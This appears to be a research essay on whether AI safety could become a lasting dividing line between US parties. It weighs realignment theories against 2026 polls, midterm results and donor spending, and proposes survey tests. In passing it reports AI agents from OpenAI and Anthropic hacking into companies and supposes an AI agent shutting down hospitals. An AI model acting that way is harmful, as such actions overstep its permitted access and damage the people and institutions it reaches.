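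When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters, 6% included AI or data centres and 93% included inflation.

Job losses from AI have been too small to cause a realignment as the Depression did. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 170 million workers, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), compared with about 25% in 1933. Workers fear far worse than has happened so far, so job losses could matter a great deal if they started to climb.

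An issue can rise much faster than AI has. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Gallup (2022) found that 55% of voters in June called gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy. Four months later the figure had fallen 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law in June, which may have satisfied some people, and others probably moved on. If AI followed the same path, a disaster in May would have lost much of its influence on voters by November, and a quick law with votes from both parties might reduce it further.

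### Which party would voters blame?

Neither party owned the issue of AI before the summer's hacks. In early July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on each of 12 subjects (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% chose the Republicans and 51% chose neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit.

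Polls in September gave conflicting results on which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle it. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. Many people probably had no settled view and answered according to the wording or their general feelings about the parties, though opinion could have moved that far in two weeks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 29% saw no difference between the parties on AI or gave no opinion, more than on any of the six other issues.

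A president is usually the easiest person to blame, and Trump's opponents can point to his support from technology companies. Those companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support his 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*. The Democratic senator Ron Wyden said that Trump had been absent because he thought the companies' owners were on his side. But Steve Bannon, one of Trump's best-known allies, made nearly the same complaint and asked for at least a "rudimentary framework" of regulation, so Republicans who listen to him can be angry about AI and stay in the party.

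Voters may also blame the companies, which would leave them little to hold against either party. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the day before a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" in September, a legal group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up his approach there as "if you break it, you pay for it".

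From January 2027, voters will find it harder to assign blame for a shock, because Democrats will run Congress while Trump remains president, and each party could blame the other. Voters had no such difficulty in 1893 and 1929, when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. A shock after 2028 would be more dangerous for the parties if one of them had won the presidency and both houses of Congress by then.

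### Geer's objection

If a disaster did make AI safety the country's main issue, Geer's 1991 argument implies that the parties would stop opposing each other on it. Leaders without polls often misjudged what voters wanted, so the two parties could end up far apart on a major question. Good polls bring parties close to the conditions of the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 model, in which they know where voters stand and move towards the middle.

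Suppose voters and parties sit on a scale from 0 (no rules on AI) to 10 (the strictest rules), and everyone votes for the nearer party. If the first party stands at 7 and the second at 3, the second wins only voters below 5, say 30% of the total. If it moves to 6, it wins everyone below 6.5. If another 15% of voters lie between 5 and 6.5, its share rises to 45%, so a party that can see this in its polling has no reason to stay at 3.

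The objection is serious because it puts two premises in conflict. The more voters care about AI safety, the more a party loses by taking the unpopular side, which is opposing regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Calcalist's *Trump's AI embrace faces backlash from his own base* (2026) reports a January survey of 2,014 Americans in which 78% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats thought AI should be regulated. The joint bills after the Hugging Face breach and Trump's remark that he was looking at controls on AI both look like the convergence that Geer predicted.

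Geer's opponents can point to cases where parties had polls and split anyway. George Gallup ran his first national poll in 1936, decades before the elections of 1968 and 1972. *Critical Elections and Political Realignments in the United States* (2019) treats those elections as critical in some sense, because the parties increasingly set themselves apart on civil rights and less on economics. More recently, the parties split over Covid-19 even though pollsters were surveying the public almost daily. These cases weaken the claim that polls always bring parties together. They do less to support a sudden realignment, because the split over civil rights grew over many years and Geer accepted that gradual change could continue.

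His argument also assumes that parties can learn what they need to know from polls, and on AI they have not been able to. A strategist who read the September polls could have concluded that AI helped the Republicans or that it helped the Democrats. Right after a disaster, opinion would probably be even less stable, and leaders might commit to positions before they knew which one was popular, as Trump arguably did with Covid-19.

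Parties can agree on a goal and still divide over what to give up for it. Hardly anyone opposes safe AI, but the senators at the September hearing split over whether slowing down would hand China the lead. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Politico poll that asked people what they would do if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Most respondents in both parties would stop (66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans), but 38% overall would carry on, a large share given how the question was worded. If a real proposal to slow down divided voters that evenly, the parties could take opposite sides on it without either adopting a hopelessly unpopular position.

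Finally, politicians answer to donors and activists as well as to the average voter. Wilkins thinks fear of the AI industry keeps both parties from using the public's mistrust of it. That would explain why politicians lag behind public opinion, but not why one party would break away. The parties would take opposing positions only if they faced different pressures, for example if unions pushed Democrats towards strict rules while investors held Republicans back.

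I find Geer's objection stronger for testing and incident reports, which are popular and place no burden on most voters, than for a slowdown or shutdown. The parties might well converge on testing and reporting but fight over a slowdown or shutdown.

### Enough voters, for long enough

Campbell estimates that the Democrats' average share of the presidential vote fell by about six points after 1896. Among 100 voters split evenly between two parties, AI could cause a change that big if six voters converted from one party to the other, giving it 56%. If nobody converted, that party would need about 14 new voters, all of them on its side, or about 11 of its opponents' voters to stop voting.

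Staying at home may be the most likely of these reactions among unhappy Republicans. Calcalist suggests that anger over AI may not be enough to make Trump's supporters switch parties but might keep some of them from voting. Abstentions can decide a close election, but people who sit out one election can return at the next. Most of the Republicans who opposed a data centre near their homes in 2026 voted for their party as usual. Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative policy group American Compass, nevertheless warned that a Democrat who campaigned on AI could "wipe the floor" with a Republican.

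Key suspected that later events had kept the division from 1928 in place. AI seems likely to produce events that would make a new division last too. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three companies, and more capable models are on the way. Repeated incidents would keep reminding people why they had changed sides.

Repeated AI disasters would cause a realignment only if the same party kept getting the blame. If voters punished the Republicans for a disaster in 2028, the next one would happen under a Democratic president who had promised to prevent it. The winners of an election about AI safety would also have much less to show voters than the Democrats of the 1930s, who could offer a pension and a recovering economy. A law that prevents a catastrophe leaves no visible result, and the other party could campaign on its visible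 costs to companies and users.

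## The arguments for gradual realignment and for none

A gradual realignment over AI safety would not need a disaster. Politicians would go on dividing by party, and each party would gain organised groups that want it to hold its position. Voters would learn which party stands where, and young people would choose a party partly for that reason. Race and abortion followed roughly this course, and both started with the parties close together or on the opposite sides from today. The difficulty is that politicians would have to keep disagreeing for 20 years or so about a technology that changes every few months.

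### Politicians who keep dividing

For decades the Democrats were the friendlier party towards technology companies. Michael Scherer of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), dates the Democrats' turn against them to January 2025, when technology billionaires attended Trump's second inauguration. Before that, he writes, Republicans were the ones who warned about censorship and centralised power. He thinks Trump's hostility to limits on AI has "solidified the shift". In the 2026 campaign, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

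But parties that can reverse their attitudes in two years can presumably reverse them again. The members of Congress whom Adams studied mostly kept the same position on abortion throughout their careers, and few politicians have shown that kind of commitment on AI.

Some Republicans were also campaigning against data centres. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin and a close ally of Trump, attacking an opponent as "data center David Crowley". In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary after calling for a federal ban on data centres. In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) concluded in August that the backlash had made both parties sceptical.

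AI safety has had less of this attention. Tech Oversight's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* describes Democrats taking up AI safety as a midterm issue, but Tech Oversight is a campaign group that has an interest in this being true. Winsor (2026), however, wrote in September in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* that Democrats had done little to turn public anger about AI into a recognisable platform, except partly on data centres.

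The best evidence for this premise may be the election to the House of Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who wrote SB 53. Adams found that the parties in Congress separated on abortion mainly through new members, and Wiener is the kind of new member who could start that process on AI safety, but he is only one member.

### Groups with a stake

If Karol is right that parties take up issues to win or keep organised groups, a lasting party division over AI safety needs groups on each side that would object if their party conceded. Four kinds of group could provide that pressure.

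| Group | Which way it leans | Why it may not divide the parties over AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Democratic | They care more about jobs, and about who controls AI, than about catastrophes |
| Technology donors | Split; the investors closest to Trump lean Republican | The main networks give to both parties |
| Religious conservatives | Republican | Some of their organisations want stricter rules, against the wishes of Republican leaders |
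| Opponents of data centres | Both parties | They can win locally without changing either party |

Unions are the clearest case. Two teachers' unions help fund Guardrails Alliance, which spent against five candidates in the general election. All five lost, including one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. Bawn and colleagues would expect a group that wants to control a party's position to punish politicians on its own side, as Guardrails Alliance did. Gage warns that the other four were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so the record looks more impressive than it is.

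Technology donors are harder to assign to a party. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by super PACs focused on AI, with $27.9 million from the technology right and $44.4 million from the safety groups and left-wing populists. Public First, the safety network, deliberately supports both parties. Four Democrats it backed won, including Wiener, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only winner among the five Republicans Gage names. The network will therefore have mostly Democratic allies in the new Congress. It could drift into the Democratic coalition without anyone intending it, though a good Republican year would push it back.

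The technology right did no better. Its network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

Religious conservatives are unlikely to leave the Republicans over AI, because abortion and other issues tie them to the party, but they could change its position on AI. Saunders mentions in *AIPolitics 19* that the investor Peter Thiel, who funded JD Vance's campaigns, worries that the vice president has become "too close to the pope", whose first encyclical dealt with AI. If religious conservatives did change the party's position, the parties would end up closer together on AI safety, and the argument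 for gradual realignment would lose a premise.

Many rural Republicans oppose data centres. Saunders points to Festus, Missouri, where voters threw out half the city council over one. Yet liberal groups often lead the campaigns. TheBlaze's *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard and Democrats pounce*, a conservative column, complains that the Citizens Action Coalition took up the cause in Indiana while Republican leaders in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. These rural Republicans are probably the voters most likely to switch to the Democrats, but they want companies to build somewhere else.

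### What voters know, and which voters

Democrats have come to dislike AI much more than Republicans do. Saunders reports that in the spring about 20% of Democrats viewed it favourably and 56% unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly, 33% to 33%. The two parties' voters are about equally worried about AI, so worry alone can't explain the gap. One explanation is that AI's most visible owners and advocates include Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and David Sacks, and Democrats who know nothing else about AI judge it by their dislike of these men.

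That quickly teaches voters which party is on which side of AI and its owners, but it teaches them little about safety tests. A Democrat who dislikes AI because of Musk may have no opinion about audits.

A partisan gap can also come from differences that have nothing to do with politics. *The Politics of AI* used a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and it reversed after also controlling for occupation and industry. Democrats used AI more because of the jobs they had. A pollster who found a similar gap on AI safety would need to rule out the same explanation before concluding that the parties had divided.

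The last premise, that new voters choose a party partly because of AI safety, has the least support. Issue evolution works through generational replacement, and on race new voters were more sharply divided than those they replaced. Given current attitudes to AI, replacement would instead narrow the partisan gap if nothing else changed. Older, white Democrats account for much of the party's hostility to AI, according to Saunders, and younger Democrats are slightly more favourable. Navigator Research's midterm finding about Generation Z is consistent with this.

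Job losses could change that. Saunders draws on the political scientist Andy Hall, who expects a real populist backlash if unemployment rises by about two points and people have a clear reason to blame AI. That would mean a rate of about 6%, up from 4.0% in November. Young workers would be among the first to notice. But Saunders points out that in a recession politicians would also blame interest rates and tariffs, and a political fight would decide which explanation voters believed. That fight would still be about jobs, and the party that won it might have no policy on catastrophic risk.

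### One more argument about business

The parties' voters may come to disagree about AI safety without many of them changing party. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, starts from the idea that most people have a social identity that shapes their politics. In his view, as Saunders summarises it, AI matters mainly to college-educated Democrats, who add it to existing causes such as opposition to Trump and to immigration enforcement. Kling predicts that anyone who speaks up for AI at the 2028 Democratic convention "will be booed out of the hall".

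Saunders agrees with him about ordinary voters. He had written in January that AI would "activate existing cleavages", much as he thinks trade and immigration did.

An invented example shows how large a partisan gap this could produce. Suppose 70 of 100 Republicans favour stricter rules on AI, the party comes out firmly against such rules, and two of the 70 care enough to leave. If half of the remaining 68 adopt the party's view, 34 of the 98 Republicans still favour the rules. Support within the party has fallen from 70% to about 35%, although only two voters have left. Based on Carsey and Layman's interviews, one would expect this pattern on an issue with low salience.

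AI would join an older dispute over regulating business. Meyerson (2026), in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, traces that dispute to the farmers and workers who turned on the railway and steel magnates in the late 19th century. Their anger helped drive the New Deal. After the Second World War, he argues, the right gave populists a different enemy, a liberal cultural elite, whom the segregationist George Wallace called "pointy-headed bureaucrats". Meyerson thinks anger at technology companies is making business the populists' target again.

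If he is right, the change under way is larger than absorption, because working-class Republicans might return to the Democrats. That would be an electoral realignment over corporate power, with AI as one grievance among several. AI safety would matter to it only if Democrats made the risk of losing control of AI part of their case against the companies, as Bernie Sanders has. Their message is more often about work, and Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects them to campaign on jobs against AI and the big technology companies. He expects Republicans to answer with blue-collar job growth and good economic headlines.

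Layman, Carsey and colleagues discuss *conflict displacement* in *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics*, in which the parties polarise over a new cross-cutting issue and move closer together on the old one. Sundquist thought this marked a realignment, and political scientists use it to tell such a realignment from absorption. Nothing like this has happened with AI. The parties fought the 2026 midterms over prices, healthcare and Trump, and those who raised AI often did so by talking about electricity bills.

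Most Republican voters want AI regulated, which is a problem for the absorption argument. The old dispute doesn't yet determine their views on AI, so their leaders would have to persuade them otherwise. Republicans did shift that far on climate change over many years, despite prominent dissent from Senator John McCain, who campaigned for limits on emissions much as Josh Hawley now campaigns for stricter rules on AI.

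### Saunders's map

The argument that AI will produce no lasting party division relies on both parties being divided internally. Saunders drew the best-known picture of this, using a map from the political scientists Gary Miller and Norman Schofield. It has two axes. The horizontal one runs from redistribution on the left to free markets on the right, and the vertical one from socially liberal at the top to socially conservative at the bottom. This gives four groups of voters:

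- liberals, who are on the left economically and socially liberal;
- populists, on the left economically and socially conservative;
- cosmopolitans, who like free markets and are socially liberal;
- conservatives, who like free markets and are socially conservative.

*Critical Elections and Political Realignments in the USA*, by Schofield, Miller and Martin, places voters on a map with a horizontal economic axis and a vertical social axis. A line separates the two parties' voters, and a realignment rotates that line. The account begins in 1860, when four candidates split the vote 40, 29, 18 and 13% and slavery put Abraham Lincoln at the opposite end of the social axis from the Southern Democrat, John Breckinridge. After the Civil War the line was roughly horizontal, with Republicans on the socially liberal side. By 1932 the parties were divided along the economic axis. In the 1960s civil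 rights began to rotate the line again.

In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders extends this account to 2024. The line dividing the parties was nearly vertical in 1960, when they mainly disagreed about economics, and has since turned by about 90 degrees, though he calls the angles visual approximations, not estimates. Liberals and cosmopolitans now vote Democratic, populists and conservatives vote Republican, and a college degree is the strongest predictor of which side someone is on. He then adds a second, vertical line for AI, with opponents on the left and supporters on the right, so it cuts through both parties.

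| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, the car workers' union | Gavin Newsom, Alex Bores, the donor Reid Hoffman |
| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon | JD Vance, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen |

On Saunders's map, the dividing line over AI falls almost exactly where the party line ran in 1960, with liberals and populists on one side and cosmopolitans and conservatives on the other, though he considers it new. If AI became the main division between the parties, the map would look much as it did under the New Deal coalition, which is close to what Meyerson expects. Saunders anticipates part of this objection, saying that the old quarrel between business and labour stayed inside the Democratic Party, whereas AI puts part of the labour left and part of the populist right on the same side.

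His placement of Newsom and Bores is a more serious problem for anyone interested in AI safety. Newsom signed California's law on frontier AI and Bores sponsored New York's, yet both count as supporters of AI. Their placement is reasonable, since each wants the industry to prosper. But it means the vertical line separates friends of AI companies from critics, and supporters of AI safety are on both sides of it, as they are in both parties.

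Democratic and Republican opponents of AI would also struggle to work together. They blame the same companies, but the Democrats Saunders has in mind want to block mergers, while Hawley has concentrated on removing the companies' legal protections. So neither a cross-party alliance nor a clean split between the parties seems close.

### Why a party can live with the split

Standard models of elections predict that both candidates will move to the centre, as Geer expected. Miller and Schofield (2003), in *Activists and Partisan Realignment in the United States*, instead trace realignments to how candidates deal with activists. In the version Schofield and colleagues set out, activists give money and time, which makes a candidate more attractive to all voters, regardless of policy. A candidate who leaves the centre loses some votes but may gain more through activists' support.

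Their model also explains how a party can keep two groups that disagree. Suppose technology investors and religious conservatives both support the Republicans. Score AI policy from 0 (strict rules) to 10 (none), and religious policy from 0 to 10, where 10 is everything the religious conservatives want. The investors' ideal is 10 and 0, and the religious conservatives' is 0 and 10. Each group's unhappiness grows with the square of the gap between the policy and its ideal, and each weighs a gap on its own issue four times as heavily as one on the other. If the candidate chooses x on AI and y on religion, the best available compromises satisfy:

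x × y = S × (10 − x) × (10 − y)

S measures how differently the two groups weigh the issues, and here it is 4 × 4 = 16. The even-handed compromise is x = y = 8, so each group gets most of what it cares about. If both groups weighed the issues equally, S would be 1 and the compromise would be x = y = 5.

If religious conservatives become alarmed about AI and weigh it as heavily as religious policy, S drops to 4 and the even-handed compromise falls to about 6.7 on each issue. Both groups get a worse bargain even though nobody's ideal policy has changed. Schofield and Miller (2007), in *Elections and Activist Coalitions in the United States*, argue that Republican success depends on balancing economic and social conservatives. On this reasoning, the party can survive its division over AI as long as most of its members care more about other issues.

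Democrats are similarly divided between unions and friends of the industry such as Hoffman. Leaders of both parties therefore have reason to keep AI off the agenda. Before the campaign, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025) described the fight over AI as splitting both coalitions, and that description still looked right after the election.

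An issue that cuts across the parties now may still divide them later. Race and abortion both did, and Adams thought abortion was able to change the parties partly because it had first cut across them. Schofield and colleagues argue that, wherever the candidates stand, two groups of voters will always be dissatisfied. A third-party candidate may mobilise them, and one of the main parties may then absorb them. Voters who distrust both parties on AI could become such a group.

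If Carmines and Stimson are right, voters will follow whichever side their party's politicians take on AI safety. Saunders and the political scientist Alan Abramowitz have long argued that voters move at least as much on their own once the parties' differences are clear. If so, the outcome would depend on what people already believe about technology and work, and party leaders could not simply pick a side for them.

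Saunders says that if AI raises unemployment or the revolt over data centres keeps spreading, and voters still don't divide over AI within an election or two, he will change his mind and conclude that he had described "a donor-class spat".

### Everyone wants it to be safe

The parties may also have nothing to divide over if AI safety stays a valence issue. Winsor described overwhelming majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour of tougher rules, and found it striking that neither party had claimed the issue. Newsweek's scorecard put the two parties' members of Congress close together on safety.

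Voters' feelings about AI may be too general for the parties to take opposite sides on them. Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, as saying that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Both parties can, and probably will, offer to give people back some control.

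The valence case has the same weakness as Geer's objection. Agreement on a goal may not survive disagreement about what people must accept to reach it. Both parties supported childhood vaccination for decades. Then Covid-19 made vaccines a question of what governments and employers could require, and Republicans became much less likely than Democrats to think childhood vaccines important. A rule that took away an AI tool people used every day would test the consensus on AI safety in a similar way.

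### A forecast from Beijing

*Artificial Intelligence, the Working Class, and the Reshaping of the US Party System* (Diao and Xi, 2026), published in the Chinese journal *Contemporary American Review*, is one of the few academic works to apply realignment theory directly to AI. Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, and Xi Qianhan, a doctoral candidate there, predict that AI is helping to move the United States into a new political cycle led by conservatives.

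In Diao and Xi's theory, new technology changes who gains and who loses, and the losers look for another party if government does not compensate them. The parties then adjust their programmes, usually around a critical election, and the resulting policies keep the new supporters loyal. An extract in 文化纵横's *最先拥抱AI的民主党，为何被AI反噬？* (2026) applies this to American history, from the power looms that preceded the collapse of the first party system in the 1820s to the blue-collar voters who decided the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. Like Mayhew, Diao and Xi doubt that realignments follow a fixed rhythm.

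In Diao and Xi's account, the Republicans are trying to build a "cross-class" coalition of technology elites and workers by loosening regulation for the elites and offering workers a more active industrial and employment policy. The Democrats have drifted away from both groups and respond to AI inconsistently. Diao and Xi add that the outcome will depend on how fast AI spreads, how unequally its benefits are shared and whether either party's policies work.

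The midterm results went against this forecast. Democrats took both chambers and, by Gage's count, flipped more than 40 House seats. They gained in the industrial Midwest, which Diao and Xi treat as decisive. Ohio elected a Democratic senator two years after Trump carried the state by 11 points, and Newsweek lists four defeated Republican House members in Pennsylvania and two in Wisconsin. Voters who switched from Trump in 2024 to the Democrats complained about Medicaid and grocery prices, which one would not expect if Republican policy were holding workers in a cross-class coalition. The Nation (2025) had described the strain a year earlier, in its account of a president who won with working-class votes and surrounded himself with technology moguls.

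One midterm can't refute a forecast about a political cycle. Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1946, but in 1948 Roosevelt's coalition kept the presidency for the Democrats and won both chambers back. Diao and Xi could also say that the Republicans' policies had failed to reach workers, and that reaching them was one of the forecast's conditions.

Two other reasons for doubt are stronger. Some technology is always changing, so one can credit almost any realignment to a new technology, including the one in the 1850s, which most historians would explain by slavery. The forecast also came before the explanation based on AI. Diao (2024), in *The 2024 U.S. Elections and the Future Trends of American Politics*, had already declared that the 2024 election opened a conservative cycle, and he attributed the Democrats' defeat to inflation, immigration and foreign crises.

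The theory also does not favour the Republicans in particular. If workers who lose out to technology turn to whichever party compensates them, Democrats could win them by offering more, and AI would then bring about a liberal cycle by the same three steps. Either way, the issue would be wages and jobs, and preventing an AI catastrophe plays no part in the mechanism Diao and Xi describe.

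## What evidence would tell the models apart

Scholars were still arguing about the 1980 election 30 years later, partly because Gallup had interviewed different people in each survey. Researchers studying AI safety can still choose what to measure, and a hypothetical example shows which years matter most.

Suppose a polling firm asks Americans every two years whether the government should test the most powerful AI models before companies release them. The table gives the partisan gap in their answers, in percentage points, under four possible histories.

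| What happens | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting jump, as in a critical election | 4 | 5 | 30 | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Surge that fades | 4 | 5 | 30 | 17 | 9 | 6 |
| Steady growth, as in secular realignment | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| Critical moment, then growth, as in issue evolution | 4 | 5 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 28 |

The lasting jump and the surge have identical numbers through 2028, so nobody could tell them apart until 2030. A simple rule is to call a jump temporary once more than half of the gain is lost. The surge gained 25 points in 2028 and had lost 13 of them (52%) by 2030, while the lasting jump had lost one point.

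Real polls are not precise enough for a pass that narrow. A poll of 1,000 people would include about 450 supporters of each party, counting independents who lean one way. If opinion in both parties is near 50%, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.96 × √(0.5 / 450), or 6.5 points. The firm could easily find a gap of 20 points in 2030 when the true gap was 17, and would then wrongly class the surge as lasting. By 2032 the true gap is down to 9 points, so that mistake is unlikely.

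Steady growth and the critical moment are harder to tell apart. From 2028 onwards they never differ by more than a point. The only useful difference is between 2026 and 2028, when the gap rises by five points under steady growth and by nine under the critical moment. To measure that rise with a margin of error of four points, the firm would need to poll around 5,300 people in each of those years, including about 2,400 supporters of each party. If nobody asked the question in 2026, later polls could not tell the two apart.

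The gaps measure only opinions, and any of the four histories could happen without changing anyone's vote. So a researcher also needs evidence about who changed, in what order, and how they voted.

### Five tests

Key wrote about votes and not about single issues, so the predictions for his two models below are inferences from his work.

| Test | Critical election | Secular realignment | Issue evolution | No lasting party issue |
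|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of change | Voters and Congress divide around one election | No fixed order | Congress divides years before voters | Voters never follow Congress, or Congress stops dividing |
| Who changes | Many converts or first-time voters at once | A few converts and newcomers at each election | Mainly young people choosing a first party | People change their opinion and keep their party |
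| Places with different exposure to AI | Move apart at one election and stay apart | Drift apart over decades | Drift apart after Congress divides | Move together, or move apart and come back |
| Opinion on AI safety and the vote | Suddenly predicts who leaves their party | Predicts a little at every election | Predicts which party new voters choose | Predicts almost nothing once earlier party is known |
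| A new president or candidate | The division survives | The division keeps growing | It keeps growing if politicians still disagree | The division shrinks |

### Which came first?

Carmines and Stimson found that Congress divided over race before voters did, and they suggested that this sequence was general enough to apply to other issues and countries. AI safety is therefore a fair test of their theory, which would be weakened if voters divided before politicians did.

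The test needs votes in Congress and a survey question that stays the same. Congress publishes recorded votes, but members don't yet vote regularly on AI safety. When they do, the date of the first party-line vote may be a misleading guide to when the parties divided, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor from January 2027. If they schedule a vote on compulsory testing that spring, the parties may split on it without any member having changed their mind. Researchers could check who sponsored earlier bills and how state legislatures voted, since the division may have started in the states.

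Surveys taken every two years also show only roughly when voters divided. Suppose Congress divides in 2027, and voters show no division in 2030 but a clear one in 2032. Voters could have divided at any time between those surveys, so the delay was between three and five years. That range includes the four-year delay Carmines and Stimson found for race, but not the much longer delay on abortion.

### Converts, newcomers and changed minds

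To separate conversion from replacement, a researcher has to interview the same people repeatedly. The American National Election Studies (ANES), the survey series that Baldassarri and Gelman used, included 2,171 people in its *2024 Time Series Study* whom it had also interviewed in 2016 and 2020. If a critical election happened in 2028, many of them would change party between interviews, whereas under issue evolution most would keep the same party.

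The panel can't show replacement by itself, because its members were all old enough to vote in 2016 and the youngest are now about 28. To see what newcomers do, a researcher would compare the panel with the 3,350 new people ANES recruited in 2024 and with new recruits in later years. People who agree to interviews for a decade are also probably more interested in politics than most, so they may notice the parties' positions sooner.

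Generational replacement can have only a limited effect on a party gap in ten years, because newcomers make up just under 15% of the electorate by the end. If the gap among everyone else stayed at 4 points, and every Democrat among the newcomers favoured testing while every Republican opposed it, the overall gap would be 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 100, or about 18 points. In the invented histories, three of the four gaps reach at least 28 points by 2034. If a real gap grew that fast, even smoothly, some people who were already voters in 2024 must have changed their party or their opinion. A gap that came only from new generations would have to grow more slowly, as it did on race.

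### Places where AI matters more

Key could compare towns because Catholics and immigrants were concentrated in some of them. The risk of an AI catastrophe is about the same in Somerville as in Ashfield, so comparing towns by their exposure to that risk would not help tell the models apart.

Places differ in their exposure to other things, such as data centres, AI companies, and jobs that AI can do. A researcher could, for example, rank counties by the share of workers in customer service and check whether the highest-ranked counties moved towards one party. That would be a good test of whether jobs were realigning voters. The researcher would learn little about AI safety, though, unless the disaster was local, for instance if an AI agent shut down hospitals in one state but not in neighbouring states.

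This test can use existing election returns and records of where companies have built data centres. It should cover several elections before the supposed break, because Somerville had been moving towards the Democrats since 1920. It should also use returns for only one office. Campbell dates the Republicans' lasting gains to 1968 in presidential voting and much later in Congress, so switching between the two could create a false break or hide a real one.

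### Does AI safety predict the vote?

Suppose that among people who were Republicans in 2026, 14% of those who favour strict AI rules vote Democratic in 2028, compared with 8% of those who oppose them. If Republicans are 45% of voters and 60% of them favour strict rules, this 6-point difference gives the Democrats 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.06, or about 1.6% of all votes, before subtracting any Democrats who leave for the opposite reason. That gain is far smaller than the drop of about six points in the Democrats' average presidential vote after 1896.

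The calculation has to use the party people named in the earlier interview. If it used their party in 2028, a Republican who had become a Democrat over AI would appear as a Democrat voting for a Democrat, and the effect of the issue would not show up in the results. The researcher would also have to allow for other opinions, because Republicans who want strict AI rules may also dislike the party's health policy.

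Asking people to name the most important issue can't replace this test, because an issue can help sort people into parties even if few of them name it as their main concern. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% chose it second. But only 1% put the environment and climate change first and 2% put abortion first, though both issues divide the parties deeply.

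### After Trump

The Democrats never nominated Al Smith for president again after 1928, yet the towns Key studied still voted differently in 1952. A lasting party division over AI safety should likewise outlast the politician associated with it. Donald Trump has opposed binding rules and is closely tied to technology companies, so some Democrats may want strict rules mainly because he doesn't. The easiest check is to ask the same survey question in 2028 and 2030 and see whether the gap between the parties shrinks once someone else is president.

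It would be a stronger test if the next president were a Democrat friendly to the AI industry or a Republican who supported compulsory AI testing. If Democratic voters then became relaxed about AI and Republicans became alarmed, the earlier gap would mostly have reflected loyalty to party leaders. If both sides kept their positions despite the president's, the division would have survived a hard test.

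Researchers can only make this comparison with questions that don't name the president.

### What the surveys ask

The Cooperative Election Study, which the polling company YouGov runs with about 50 universities and research institutes, names Trump in its only question about AI. According to YouGov's *Draft of 2026 Pre-election questionnaire* (2026), the question is in a list of Trump's actions and asks whether people support or oppose his proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The question is about preemption, and Trump's name will have pushed many people towards their party's answer. It may well produce a large partisan gap on a ban that senators voted 99–1 to remove. The draft also lists bills before Congress, but none about AI.

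The study suits these tests in other ways. It records people's party identification, vote and zip code, so a researcher could match each answer to local conditions. Scholars can also pay to add their own questions. Tisch College at Tufts University lists the 2025 price as $14,000 for 1,000 people and $11 for each additional person. At that rate, a survey of 5,300 people would cost $61,300, and running it in 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2034 would cost about $245,000. AI super PACs spent roughly four times that on the average race they entered in 2026. Some team may already have asked about AI safety, but teams keep their own data private for a time.

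ANES has the better panel. Before the 2024 election, it asked which party would better handle the economy, immigration and the environment, but it didn't ask about AI (ANES 2026). It also asked people to place themselves and each presidential candidate on a seven-point scale between protecting the environment and helping business. The same format would work for AI safety, with compulsory testing at one end and no rules at the other. The answers would show how far apart the parties' supporters were and whether they saw a difference between the candidates.

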